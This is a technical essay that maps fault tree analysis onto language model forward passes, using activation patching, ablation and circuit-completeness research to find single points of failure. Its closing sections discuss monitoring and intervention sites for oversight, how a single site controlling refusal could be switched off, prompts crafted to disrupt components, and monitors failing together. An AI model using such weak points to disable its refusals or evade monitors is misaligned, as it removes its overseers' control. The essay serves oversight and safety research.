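# Single points of failure inside language model computations and their use for oversight

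## Single points of failure, fault trees and the forward pass

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone stops a system from working. Reliability engineers look for such parts in aircraft, power plants and data centres, and fault tree analysis is one of their main methods. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted event and works down through logical gates to the part failures that could cause it. Engineers can use the tree to list the smallest combinations of part failures that are enough to cause the event. If a combination contains only one failure, the part that fails is a single point of failure.

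A large language model is also a system of many interacting parts. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token requires a run of the whole model from input to prediction, called a forward pass. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, remove or replace parts of the forward pass and measure the effect on the prediction. Much as an engineer would, they want to know which parts the system cannot do without.

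### Origins in missile safety

Ericson (1999) credits fault trees to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs, who developed the technique for the US Air Force around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman, a nuclear intercontinental ballistic missile. Boeing began using the technique in 1963. Its *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* set out to determine the probability of an inadvertent or faulty launch, identify the failures that contributed too much to that probability, and recommend corrections. In the plan's worked example, an inadvertent launch means at least that the silo cover comes off and the first stage ignites. Three branches of the tree lead to this event. The launch sequence could start when it should not, random failures could produce the launch events without any sequence, or the system could enter the sequence partway through after random failures had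 already completed the skipped steps.

The method then spread to other industries. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later guide for designers, describes how Minuteman engineers used the critical paths in their trees to eliminate or control hazards before accidents occurred, and how the company adapted the technique to aircraft. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) is based on a course that had trained staff and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Ruijters and Stoelinga still recommend the handbook as the comprehensive introduction to the standard form of the method.

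### Events, gates and cut sets

The top event is the unwanted event at the head of the tree, such as a reactor's containment spray failing to start on demand or a car failing to start when the driver turns the key. Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific gives too narrow a view. A tree contains only the faults that contribute to its top event and that the analyst finds credible, so a tree for one kind of failure may not cover another. The basic events at the bottom are usually failures of single parts, and the analyst does not break them down further.

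Gates join the levels. An OR gate's output occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs. For example, a valve is stuck closed if its hardware has failed, someone has made an error, or a test has left it closed. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur. In the handbook's example, a plant loses its onsite direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. Because the gates combine failures rather than successes, an AND gate indicates redundancy, while an OR gate shows that any one of the input failures is enough to cause the output.

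A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. Its order is the number of events in it, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it also causes the top event. Formally, let φ(S) equal 1 if the top event occurs when exactly the basic events in S have occurred, and 0 otherwise. Then C is a cut set if φ(C) = 1, and that cut set is minimal if φ(C′) = 0 for every proper subset C′ of C. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set of order one.

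A path set is a set of parts whose working is enough to prevent the top event, even if every other part fails. Every cut set shares at least one part with every path set. Otherwise, all the parts of a cut set could fail while all the parts of a path set worked, and the top event would both occur and not occur. A single point of failure is a cut set with only one part, so it belongs to every path set. Conversely, if a part belongs to every path set, the remaining parts cannot prevent the top event without it, so its failure alone causes the top event. One can therefore identify a single point of failure either by breaking parts one at a time or by finding every path set and looking for a part they all share.

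### Two pumps and a shared feeder

Suppose a plant has two pumps, A and B, and either can meet the demand alone. Each fails with probability 0.01 over some fixed period. The top event is the failure of both pumps, so an AND gate joins the two failures and the only minimal cut set is {A, B}. If the failures are independent, the top event has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Schematex's *Fault-tree minimal cut sets*, a worked note from the maker of a diagramming tool, then adds an electrical feeder, F, that supplies both pumps and fails with probability 0.005. Pumping now stops if the feeder fails or if both pumps fail:

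T = F ∨ (A ∧ B)

The minimal cut sets are {F}, of order one, and {A, B}, of order two. Vesely and colleagues approximate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, which gives 0.005 + 0.0001 = 0.0051. (The exact figure, after subtracting the chance that both sets occur together, is 0.0050995.) The feeder accounts for 98 per cent of the total. It is half as likely to fail as either pump, but including it raises the calculated probability of system failure about fiftyfold.

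The arithmetic also shows where spending on safety would help. The figures below are based on the same approximation and the assumption that all failures are independent.

| System | Minimal cut sets | Probability of losing all pumping |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, supply ignored | {A, B} | 0.0001 |
| Two pumps, one feeder | {F}, {A, B} | 0.0051 |
| Three pumps, one feeder | {F}, {A, B, C} | 0.005001 |
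| Two pumps, two feeders that can each supply both | {F₁, F₂}, {A, B} | 0.000125 |

Adding a second feeder cuts the risk by a factor of about forty, whereas adding a third pump changes almost nothing. Engineers therefore list cut sets by order and examine the smallest first. If single parts each have about a one in a thousand chance of failing, cut sets of order one, two and three have probabilities of roughly 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. Vesely and colleagues call this ranking only a gross indication, since real parts differ in reliability. They also restate the common design rule that no single component failure may cause the system to fail as a requirement that the tree contain no minimal cut set of order one.

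Current practice is much the same. *Cut Set Analysis* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, works through a fault tree with six basic events and five minimal cut sets, one of which contains a single event. The top event has a probability of 0.0101. Assuming that the single point of failure never fails lowers this to 0.000103, about a hundredth of the original value. Assuming that one of the redundant parts is certain to fail raises the probability only from 0.0101 to 0.0104. Weglian's remedies include adding redundant or diverse ways to do the same job.

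### Common causes

All these multiplications assume that failures are independent, but redundant parts are often less independent than they look. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, which has a probability of 0.1. The output also has a probability of 0.1, but treating the inputs as independent gives 0.01.

A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. An operator may miscalibrate every sensor in the plant, a break in one steam line may knock out all the instruments in a control panel, or a pump and its spare may share a defect because they came from the same factory. To include a known common cause, the analyst replaces each affected basic event with an OR gate that joins the part's own failure to the shared cause. The feeder is an example. Pump A is out of action if A or F occurs,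 pump B is out of action if B or F occurs, and the system needs both to be out:

(A ∨ F) ∧ (B ∨ F) = F ∨ (A ∧ B)

The tree at first had only a cut set of order two. It now also has one of order one, although the pumps have not changed. Nothing in the original tree indicates that F exists, so finding common causes depends on experts who know the system's surroundings, as Ruijters and Stoelinga note. In its 2022 proposal for new safety assessment rules, the US Federal Aviation Administration defined a single failure to include any set of occurrences that cannot be shown to be independent.

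Redundancy can also disappear without anyone noticing. If pump A broke last month and no alarm sounded, pump B is already a single point of failure, even if the drawings show two working pumps. The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood that two failures combine to cause a catastrophic outcome when either could stay hidden for more than one flight.

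### The forward pass of a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Software first splits the input text into tokens, and each token occupies one position in the sequence. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The residual stream at each position is a vector that starts as the token's embedding, and every later stage of the model reads it and adds to it.

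The stages come in layers, from a dozen in small models to a hundred or more in some large ones. A layer has two kinds of machinery, attention heads and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). If r_p is the residual stream at position p on entering a layer, then the layer does the following, leaving aside some rescaling of the vectors:

r_p′ = r_p + Σ_h a_h(r_1, …, r_p)

r_p″ = r_p′ + m(r_p′)

Here a_h is the output of attention head h, the sum runs over all the heads in the layer, and m is the output of the MLP. Both lines are additions, so each part adds a vector to the stream, and that vector stays there unless a later part cancels it.

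Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes scores only for that position and each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from these positions to the current one. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons. In the simplest design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

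After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. When the input is "The Colosseum is in", the prediction comes from the position of "in", so information about the Colosseum can affect the prediction only if attention heads move it there from an earlier position.

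Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the division of labour with an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component matters for this completion. Researchers call a subset of components that carries out a task a circuit, and real circuits are much messier than this one.

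Here, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can remove or replace: a head, a neuron, a whole MLP layer, or an edge, which is the connection through which one component affects another. A site is a place where someone could read or change the activations, the numbers that the model computes during a forward pass. It may be a component, or the residual stream at one position and one layer. A model has many possible sites. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 144 heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and more than 36,000 neurons, all of them active at every position. A bottleneck is a site, or a very small set of sites, through which a computation must pass to affect the output.

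### Patching and ablation

Activation patching is the standard way to find which sites matter for a given prediction. A researcher replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", whose answers are Rome and Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a patch between them tests only the parts of the computation that depend on it.

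The Colosseum prompt is the clean prompt, and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on both, saves the activations, and can then patch activations from either run into the other.

Noising tests whether the activation at a site is necessary by putting corrupted values into the clean run. As the model processes "The Colosseum is in", the researcher overwrites the activation at one site, such as the output of one MLP layer, with its value from the Louvre run. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, it depended on the original value at that site.

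Denoising tests for sufficiency by putting clean values into the corrupted run. For example, the model processes "The Louvre is in" with one activation from the Colosseum run. If the prediction moves to Rome, that activation was enough to restore the answer in an otherwise corrupted computation.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose it is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Noising a certain site lowers it from +4 to +1, three eighths of the way to the corrupted value. Denoising the same site raises it from −4 to +3, seven eighths of the way back to the clean value. The site is then nearly sufficient for the answer but far from necessary, as happens when the information about the landmark also reaches the output by another route. A researcher who ran only the denoising test might mistake the site for a bottleneck.

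The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. In the "Nobel Peace" example, with random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are necessary, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves a random word in place of "Peace", whereas the neuron's clean value already reflects everything that came before it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and this asymmetry matters when deciding whether a pair of components acts as an AND gate or an OR gate.

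The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment tests, much as the top event determines what belongs in a fault tree. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the sites that encode the text's language. Patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country would locate the sites that determine which fact the model retrieves. A site that matters in one comparison may be irrelevant in another, and a patching result applies only to the prompts used to produce it.

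Ablation, the blunter method, removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. The last of these amounts to noising. Ablation to zero or to an average needs no second prompt, and it is closer to what an engineer means by the failure of a part. But it removes everything the component carries. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" reflect the landmark, the fact that the text is in English, and the fact that it states where something is, and an ablation can spoil the answer by destroying any of these. Zero also has no special meaning for most activations, so setting one to zero can put the model in a state it never enters in normal use. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching in most situations. Either method can understate a component's importance, because in some models backup components partly compensate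 for the damage.

### What an overseer might do at a site

An overseer is responsible for keeping a model's behaviour within bounds. It can be the model's developer, a company that deploys the model, an outside evaluator, or an automated system working for one of them. An overseer can use a site inside the forward pass in two ways.

Monitoring means reading the activations at a site, without changing them, to learn something about the computation, such as whether the model is processing a request for help with a crime. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. Intervention means changing the activations at a site during the forward pass to change what the model does, such as making it refuse the request.

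An intervention needs a site that has a causal effect on the behaviour. The site also needs high specificity, meaning that acting there changes the targeted behaviour and little else. Monitoring only requires that the property can be read reliably and in time, which may be possible even at a site that has no effect on the output. Patching and ablation measure causal effect, so their results bear directly on where to intervene. They provide only part of the evidence needed to choose where to monitor, which also requires evidence about probes.

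When a language model works out its next token, are there places the computation has to pass through, and are they good places to watch the model or change what it does?

An engineer who finds that a plant depends on one shared feeder installs a second, and keeps adding redundancy until no cut set of order one remains. An overseer who wants to stop a model from carrying out a harmful task may instead hope to find a single site that every route to the behaviour passes through, because a change there would block all the routes and a monitor there would cover them all. Redundancy would make the behaviour harder to prevent. If the overseer wants to keep the behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, redundancy is desirable again, because someone else could switch off refusal at a single site that controls it. Relying on one monitor at one site also gives the oversight system a single point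 of failure.

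## Translating a forward pass into a fault tree

Drawing a fault tree for a forward pass takes the same steps as drawing one for a pumping station. The analyst defines the top event, lists the parts that can fail, works out how their failures combine, and identifies the minimal cut sets. For a language model, the top event is an unacceptable change in the output on a given prompt or set of prompts, such as the correct answer no longer being the most likely next token. The basic events are losses of components, where a component counts as lost when a researcher ablates it or overwrites it with its value from a corrupted prompt.

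The gates are harder to establish. Engineers can usually work out a plant's gates from its drawings, but a diagram of a transformer model shows only that almost any component may influence almost any later one. Researchers therefore have to infer from experiments which connections matter for a prediction and how they combine.

No known paper computes the minimal cut sets of a language model's forward pass. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in vocabulary. It uses a graph of how faults spread through a transformer to diagnose programming errors during training, such as a fine-tuning add-on attached to layers that the forward pass no longer uses. But research on circuits has produced most of the pieces of a fault tree, largely under other names.

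### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to another. Several edges may lead to the same component, and the paper defines three ways they can combine. Suppose A1 and A2 both send signals to B. In an AND gate, B affects the output only if both signals are present. In an OR gate, either signal is enough. In an ADDER gate, B is the sum of the two senders' contributions.

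To show how the gates behave, Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each output a constant. The constant is 1, except that A2 outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version. A function m then acts on the sum x of the two outputs. It uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

- AND: m(x) = ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
- ADDER: m(x) = ReLU(x)

Removing a head sets its output to zero, which gives these results:

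| Gate | Both heads present | A1 removed | A2 removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads present and removes one. Removing either head lowers the AND gate's output from 1 to 0, so noising identifies both. The OR gate's output stays at 1, so both heads look irrelevant. Denoising starts with both heads removed and restores one. Restoring either head raises the OR gate's output from 0 to 1, but the AND gate's output stays at 0 because the other head is still missing. The ADDER gate's output changes in both tests.

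Most automated methods for finding circuits rely on noising. Methods that estimate each edge's effect with all the other edges intact miss OR gates completely. Greedy methods, which permanently delete an edge if its removal seems harmless, keep one edge of each OR gate, because once one is gone, the other becomes essential. The search order determines which edge survives. EdgePruning learns which edges to keep from a random starting point, so its results also vary. When Chen and colleagues used it to find 1,000-edge circuits with different random seeds, the circuits differed from one another by about 90 more edges under noising alone than under noising and denoising combined.

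They then used the two tests to sort the edges of a real model. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. To check the labels, they tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They removed one or two randomly chosen edges into the same receiver, repeated this 30 times for each receiver, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

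Removing two edges from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one edge from an OR gate did little damage, and removing two from an ADDER gate did significantly more than removing one. All three results fit the definitions of the gates, but the AND result is better evidence than the OR result. An edge gets the OR label only if noising it alone has too little effect to register, so removing one OR edge was almost certain to do little damage. The method of sorting edges into gates does not ensure that removing a second AND edge adds so little damage.

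The labels also depend on how many edges each test is allowed to keep. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore gave both circuits about the same number of edges, because they found that their measures of mislabelling were acceptable near that point.

Earlier research had identified what many of the heads in this task do. Using those results, Chen and colleagues found that AND gates usually combine heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always combine heads with the same function, like a pump and its spare. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, which complicates the translation because a standard fault tree has no gate that adds.

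### Turning success into failure

The gates above describe when a component works, whereas the gates of a fault tree describe when it fails. Moving from one to the other swaps AND and OR:

not (A1 ∧ A2) = (not A1) ∨ (not A2)

not (A1 ∨ A2) = (not A1) ∧ (not A2)

If component B needs input from both of its senders, losing either one disables it, so an AND gate in the circuit becomes an OR gate in the fault tree and each sender is a single point of failure for B. If B needs only one sender, it fails only when both do, so an OR gate becomes an AND gate. A fault tree that kept the circuit's gates unchanged would show redundant senders as single points of failure and miss the real ones.

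Engineers use the same swap to form the dual of a fault tree, exchanging AND and OR gates and replacing each failure with the corresponding non-failure (Ruijters and Stoelinga). The minimal cut sets of the dual are the minimal path sets of the original tree, so one algorithm can find both kinds of set.

Noising one component at a time identifies cut sets of order one, while denoising one at a time identifies path sets with a single member. Noising misses OR gates, but this doesn't matter if someone wants only the single points of failure, because testing every component alone will find all of them for the chosen prompt and top event. It will not find the pairs and larger groups that matter when the model has spare components.

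### One circuit, two fault trees

Chen and colleagues combine the three gates in a toy circuit:

B1 = A1 ∧ A2

B2 = A3 ∨ A4

C = B1 + B2

Only C feeds the output. If B1 and B2 each equal 1 when they work and 0 when they fail, C equals 2 in the intact circuit. The top event of a fault tree either occurs or does not, so the analyst has to decide how far C may fall before the task counts as failed.

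Under a strict criterion, the task needs both B1 and B2. It then fails if A1 fails, if A2 fails, or if A3 and A4 both fail. Writing a1 for the failure of A1, and so on:

T = a1 ∨ a2 ∨ (a3 ∧ a4)

The minimal cut sets are {A1}, {A2} and {A3, A4}, so the circuit has two single points of failure.

Under a lenient criterion, either B1 or B2 is enough, and the task fails only if both are lost:

T = (a1 ∨ a2) ∧ (a3 ∧ a4) = (a1 ∧ a3 ∧ a4) ∨ (a2 ∧ a3 ∧ a4)

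The minimal cut sets are now {A1, A3, A4} and {A2, A3, A4}. The circuit no longer has a single point of failure, although nothing inside it has changed.

The same reasoning applies to any sum. Suppose the output y is a sum of positive contributions c_i from components that do not otherwise affect one another, and the task fails if the output drops below a threshold τ. Losing the components in a set S causes failure exactly when

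Σ_{i∈S} c_i > y − τ

The margin is y − τ, and a component is a single point of failure only if its contribution exceeds the margin. Suppose three heads contribute 1 each. With a threshold of 2.5, every head is a single point of failure. With a threshold of 2, the task survives the loss of any one head but not of any two. Fault trees can represent this case with a voting gate, whose output occurs if at least k of its N inputs occur. With a threshold of 0.5, the task fails only if all three heads are lost.

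A natural threshold for failure is a logit difference of zero, the point at which another token overtakes the correct answer. The correct answer's initial lead varies between prompts, so the same head can be a single point of failure where the lead is small and dispensable where it is large.

The minimal cut sets also depend on which parts are counted as able to fail. The cut sets above assume that only A1 to A4 can fail, but a researcher can also ablate B1, B2 or C. If C is counted, {C} is a minimal cut set under both criteria. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) points out that two fault trees can agree on which combinations of basic events cause the top event and still differ as causal models, because their intermediate events may represent real subsystems that someone can intervene on. Most fault tree analysis ignores these differences,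 but they matter more in a neural network, where researchers routinely intervene on intermediate steps.

### Probabilities and importance

Suppose that A1 to A4 each fail independently with probability 0.01. Under the strict criterion, the task succeeds if A1 and A2 both work and A3 and A4 do not both fail. The probability of the top event is therefore

P(T) = 1 − 0.99² × (1 − 0.01²) = 1 − 0.9801 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.020

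Under the lenient criterion it is

P(T) = (1 − 0.99²) × 0.01² = 0.0199 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000002

Changing the threshold lowers the calculated risk about ten thousandfold.

Engineers also rank individual parts by importance. Ruijters and Stoelinga survey several measures of this, including Birnbaum's. A part is critical in a state of the system if changing that part alone changes whether the top event occurs, and its Birnbaum importance is the fraction of states in which it is critical. For each part of the toy circuit, the other three can be in eight states. Under the strict criterion, A1 is critical in the three states where A2 works and at least one of A3 and A4 works. A3 is critical only in the one state where A1 and A2 work and A4 has failed.

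This count weights all states equally. Weighting each state by its probability instead gives A1 an importance of 0.99 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.990 and A3 an importance of 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.0098.

| Criterion | Part | Fraction of states in which it is critical | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A1 | 0.375 | 0.990 |
| Strict | A3 | 0.125 | 0.0098 |
| Lenient | A1 | 0.125 | 0.000099 |
| Lenient | A3 | 0.375 | 0.000199 |

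A1 matters about a hundred times as much as A3 under the strict criterion and half as much under the lenient one.

Ablation is a narrower measure than weighted importance. Ablating A1 in an otherwise intact model tests only whether A1 is critical when every other component works. Under the strict criterion, A1 is critical in that state and A3 is not. The weighted importances are close to these results because the components are so reliable that the other three all work 97 per cent of the time. Denoising tests whether restoring one component rescues the task when all the others have failed. Restoring A3 does so under the lenient criterion but not under the strict one. Neither test covers the six remaining combinations of the other three components working or failing, so a component that matters mainly in those combinations can look unimportant in both tests.

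### Path sets, circuits and blocking sets

A single point of failure belongs to every path set. More generally, the minimal cut sets are the minimal hitting sets of the path sets, where a hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. Every cut set must contain a member of every path set, and any group of failures that does so leaves no path set intact, so the top event occurs.

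In the toy circuit, the minimal path sets under the strict criterion are {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2, A4}, so the minimal hitting sets are {A1}, {A2} and {A3, A4}. Under the lenient criterion, the minimal path sets are {A1, A2}, {A3} and {A4}, so the minimal hitting sets are {A1, A3, A4} and {A2, A3, A4}. Under both criteria, the minimal hitting sets are the cut sets found earlier.

Researchers who look for circuits call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the model's output when they ablate everything else, which makes it a path set. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it destroys the behaviour, which makes it a cut set. They show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate.

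A circuit pruned to be small and faithful can therefore contain bottlenecks that the full model does not have. If the pruned toy circuit keeps A3 and drops A4, A3 is essential within it, even though A4 would take over if A3 were removed from the full model. To show that a component is a single point of failure, a researcher has to remove it from the full model.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply the hitting-set rule in the other direction, to find small circuits. A blocking set, their term for a cut set, is a set of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit among the rest. They prove that the smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is the smallest faithful circuit, and that the smallest hitting set of all the faithful circuits is the smallest blocking set. The proof assumes that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are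 added to it.

Hadad and colleagues' algorithm removes components one at a time, then in pairs, then in larger groups, and records which removals break the network. The first round is a complete search for single points of failure. The algorithm then computes the smallest set that contains at least one component from every recorded group. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set, and if the set is itself faithful, it is the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues ran the algorithm with groups of up to three on small image classifiers, and some of the circuits they found matched this lower bound.

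Evidence from transformers suggests that a single prediction can have several path sets. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) searches for small groups of components that are enough to produce one prediction. In one sample, the groups had a median size of six. The search found a sufficient group for 89 per cent of predictions from its usual starting point and for 85 per cent from a random draw of components. Where both searches succeeded, the two groups had an overlap of 0.31 (the number of components they shared divided by the number in at least one of them), compared with 0.0004 for random groups of the same sizes. An overlap of 0.31 means that two groups of six share about three components.

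If the hitting-set rule holds, a single point of failure must appear in every path set. Two searches for path sets can therefore eliminate many candidates quickly. The components found in both sets may still not be single points of failure, because another path set might avoid them.

### The cost of exact search

Finding the single points of failure for one prompt takes little compute. In GPT-2 small, testing each attention head alone takes 144 runs. Testing every pair of heads takes 10,296, and every triple 487,344. Testing every pair of neurons would take about 680 million.

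*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves how hard such searches are in the worst case for multilayer perceptrons, with individual neurons as the components. Deciding whether removing some set of at most u neurons would change the output on one input is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding a set close to the smallest is also intractable under all five notions of approximation the paper considers, and keeping the network shallow does not help. Finding what the paper calls a necessary circuit, a small set of neurons that includes at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit, is also NP-hard.

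Some narrower questions are manageable. An overseer with a shortlist of components may want to know whether removing any k of them would change the output. This problem is hard in general, but the computation required depends mainly on the length of the list. Twenty heads have about a million subsets, which is few enough to test on a small model. It is also easy to find a faithful circuit together with one component whose removal breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods are well suited to finding circuits of this weaker kind, which may contain many superfluous components.

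These results describe the hardest possible networks. Trained models could have structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also argue that the results are relevant to transformers, which contain multilayer perceptrons.

In neuroscience, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) prove a still stronger result in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, but it does not carry over to forward passes. They study vital sets, groups of neurons that include at least one neuron from every sub-circuit capable of producing a behaviour. Finding even single vital neurons is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The problem is this hard because their circuits contain loops, so even simulating one may take a very long time. A forward pass has no loops and finishes in a fixed number of steps.

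Single points of failure are hard to establish in a language model because the range of inputs is so large. One prompt can show that a head is dispensable for that prompt, but a claim about all harmful requests covers far more prompts than anyone can run. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) similarly proves that checking whether a decision system can do without one of its inputs in every permitted case is coNP-complete, which is hard in much the same way as NP-complete problems are. In one example, a digit classifier reads images in sixteen blocks. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its answers on 510 test images, but preserving them on every permitted image took fifteen.

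Hadad and colleagues found a comparable gap for circuits. When they checked faithfulness only on sampled inputs, 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed faithful throughout a small neighbourhood of those inputs. Their method for proving faithfulness across the whole neighbourhood raised this to 100 per cent with circuits of similar size. The method took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit on average, compared with less than a second for sampling, and current verification tools cannot handle the largest models. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists the complexity of a related problem, analysing a network with exactly one corrupted parameter, as unknown but probably NP-hard.

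### When a second removal repairs the first

Standard fault trees are monotone, meaning that once the top event has occurred, further failures cannot undo it. The rule that links cut sets to path sets depends on this property, which neural networks may lack.

Hadad and colleagues give a small counterexample built from XOR, an operation that returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and six components:

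- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The output is the XOR of all six. The two copies of x1 cancel, as do the two copies of x1 ⊕ x2, so the output always equals x2. Removing a component sets its value to 0.

Now consider the circuit {v1, v2, v3}, which also computes x2. Removing v2 leaves x2 ⊕ x1, which is wrong. Removing v3 as well leaves x2, which is right again. The example also separates four levels of minimality, from weakest to strongest:

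| Level | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

In a monotone system, if removing any single component makes a circuit fail, removing several does too, so local minimality and subset minimality are the same. They differ here, so a search that tests only one removal at a time can stop at {v1, v2, v3} even though v1 alone is enough.

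In the full network, removing any one of v1 to v5 changes the function the network computes, so single ablations identify five single points of failure. Yet v1 is sufficient when all other components are removed, and so is the pair {v2, v4}. These two circuits share no component, which in a monotone system would rule out any single point of failure, contradicting the ablation results.

Engineers can use NOT gates to represent a failure that repairs the system, but Ruijters and Stoelinga note that a tree with this property often indicates a modelling error. In a language model it may be accurate, since some attention heads suppress the answer that other heads support. An overseer therefore cannot assume that ablating more components will suppress a behaviour more thoroughly.

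Hadad and colleagues recover monotonicity by tightening the definition of a faithful circuit. The circuit has to give the right answer whatever values the other components take, in any combination, within the range that the network can produce. In the XOR network, only circuits that contain all of v1 to v5 pass this test, because any one of these components could flip the output if left free to vary. The five single points of failure then belong to every path set, which removes the contradiction. However, this test is much more demanding than ordinary ablation.

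### Failures without failure rates

The probabilities in the toy example have no obvious counterpart in a language model. Engineers can estimate how often a pump wears out, but an attention head applies the same function every time and has no failure rate. It stops contributing to a task when someone ablates it or when the prompt is unlike those on which it usually contributes.

One could define a head's failure probability as the share of prompts on which it does not do its job. All the heads process the same prompt, so one unusual phrasing may disrupt many of them together, which would be a common-cause failure. If one prompt in a thousand disables all four senders in the toy circuit, the probability of failure under the lenient criterion rises from 0.000002 to about 0.001, roughly a five-hundredfold increase. Monitors that read the same activations may fail together for similar reasons.

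Ignoring large cut sets, as engineers often do, is unsafe when the failures are deliberate. An overseer can ablate ten heads at once, and an attacker can keep adjusting a prompt until it disrupts as many components as necessary. The cut sets still show which combinations of components are enough to cause a failure. A cut set's order is the number of components an intervention has to reach, but it no longer indicates how likely the failure is.

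Cut sets also describe what could go wrong, whereas an investigator explaining one harmful output wants to know what did go wrong. Caltais and colleagues connect these questions using Halpern and Pearl's definitions of actual causation, which identify the events that caused an outcome in a particular case. Suppose that the toy circuit fails under the strict criterion on a run in which A1, A3 and A4 were all lost. Restoring A1 alone would not have prevented the failure, because A3 and A4 would still have been missing. Restoring only A3 or only A4 would not have prevented it either, because A1 would still have been missing. A simple counterfactual test that restores one component at a time therefore identifies none of the three as a cause.

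Halpern and Pearl's definitions of actual cause allow for such overlaps. Under two of the three versions that Caltais and colleagues study, if every event in a minimal cut set has occurred, each of those events is an actual cause. {A1} and {A3, A4} have both occurred, so the losses of A1, A3 and A4 are all actual causes. Patching one activation at a time after an incident can miss causes in the same way as the simple test.

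### Separate trees for the behaviour and the safeguard

An overseer usually wants to prevent a behaviour and preserve a safeguard, and each needs its own tree. In the behaviour tree, the top event is that the model fails to carry out a harmful task, so a minimal cut set of order one is a single failure the overseer could induce to stop the task. In the safeguard tree, the top event is that the model fails to refuse, so a minimal cut set of order one is a weakness in the safeguard.

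In a language model, a harmful output requires the components that perform the task to work and those that refuse it to fail. A single tree with that output as its top event would therefore have to combine successes with failures. In a similar example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, an oil spill, both events are failures. An AND gate joins a burst pipe, which starts the spill, and an emergency valve that is stuck open and fails to stop it.

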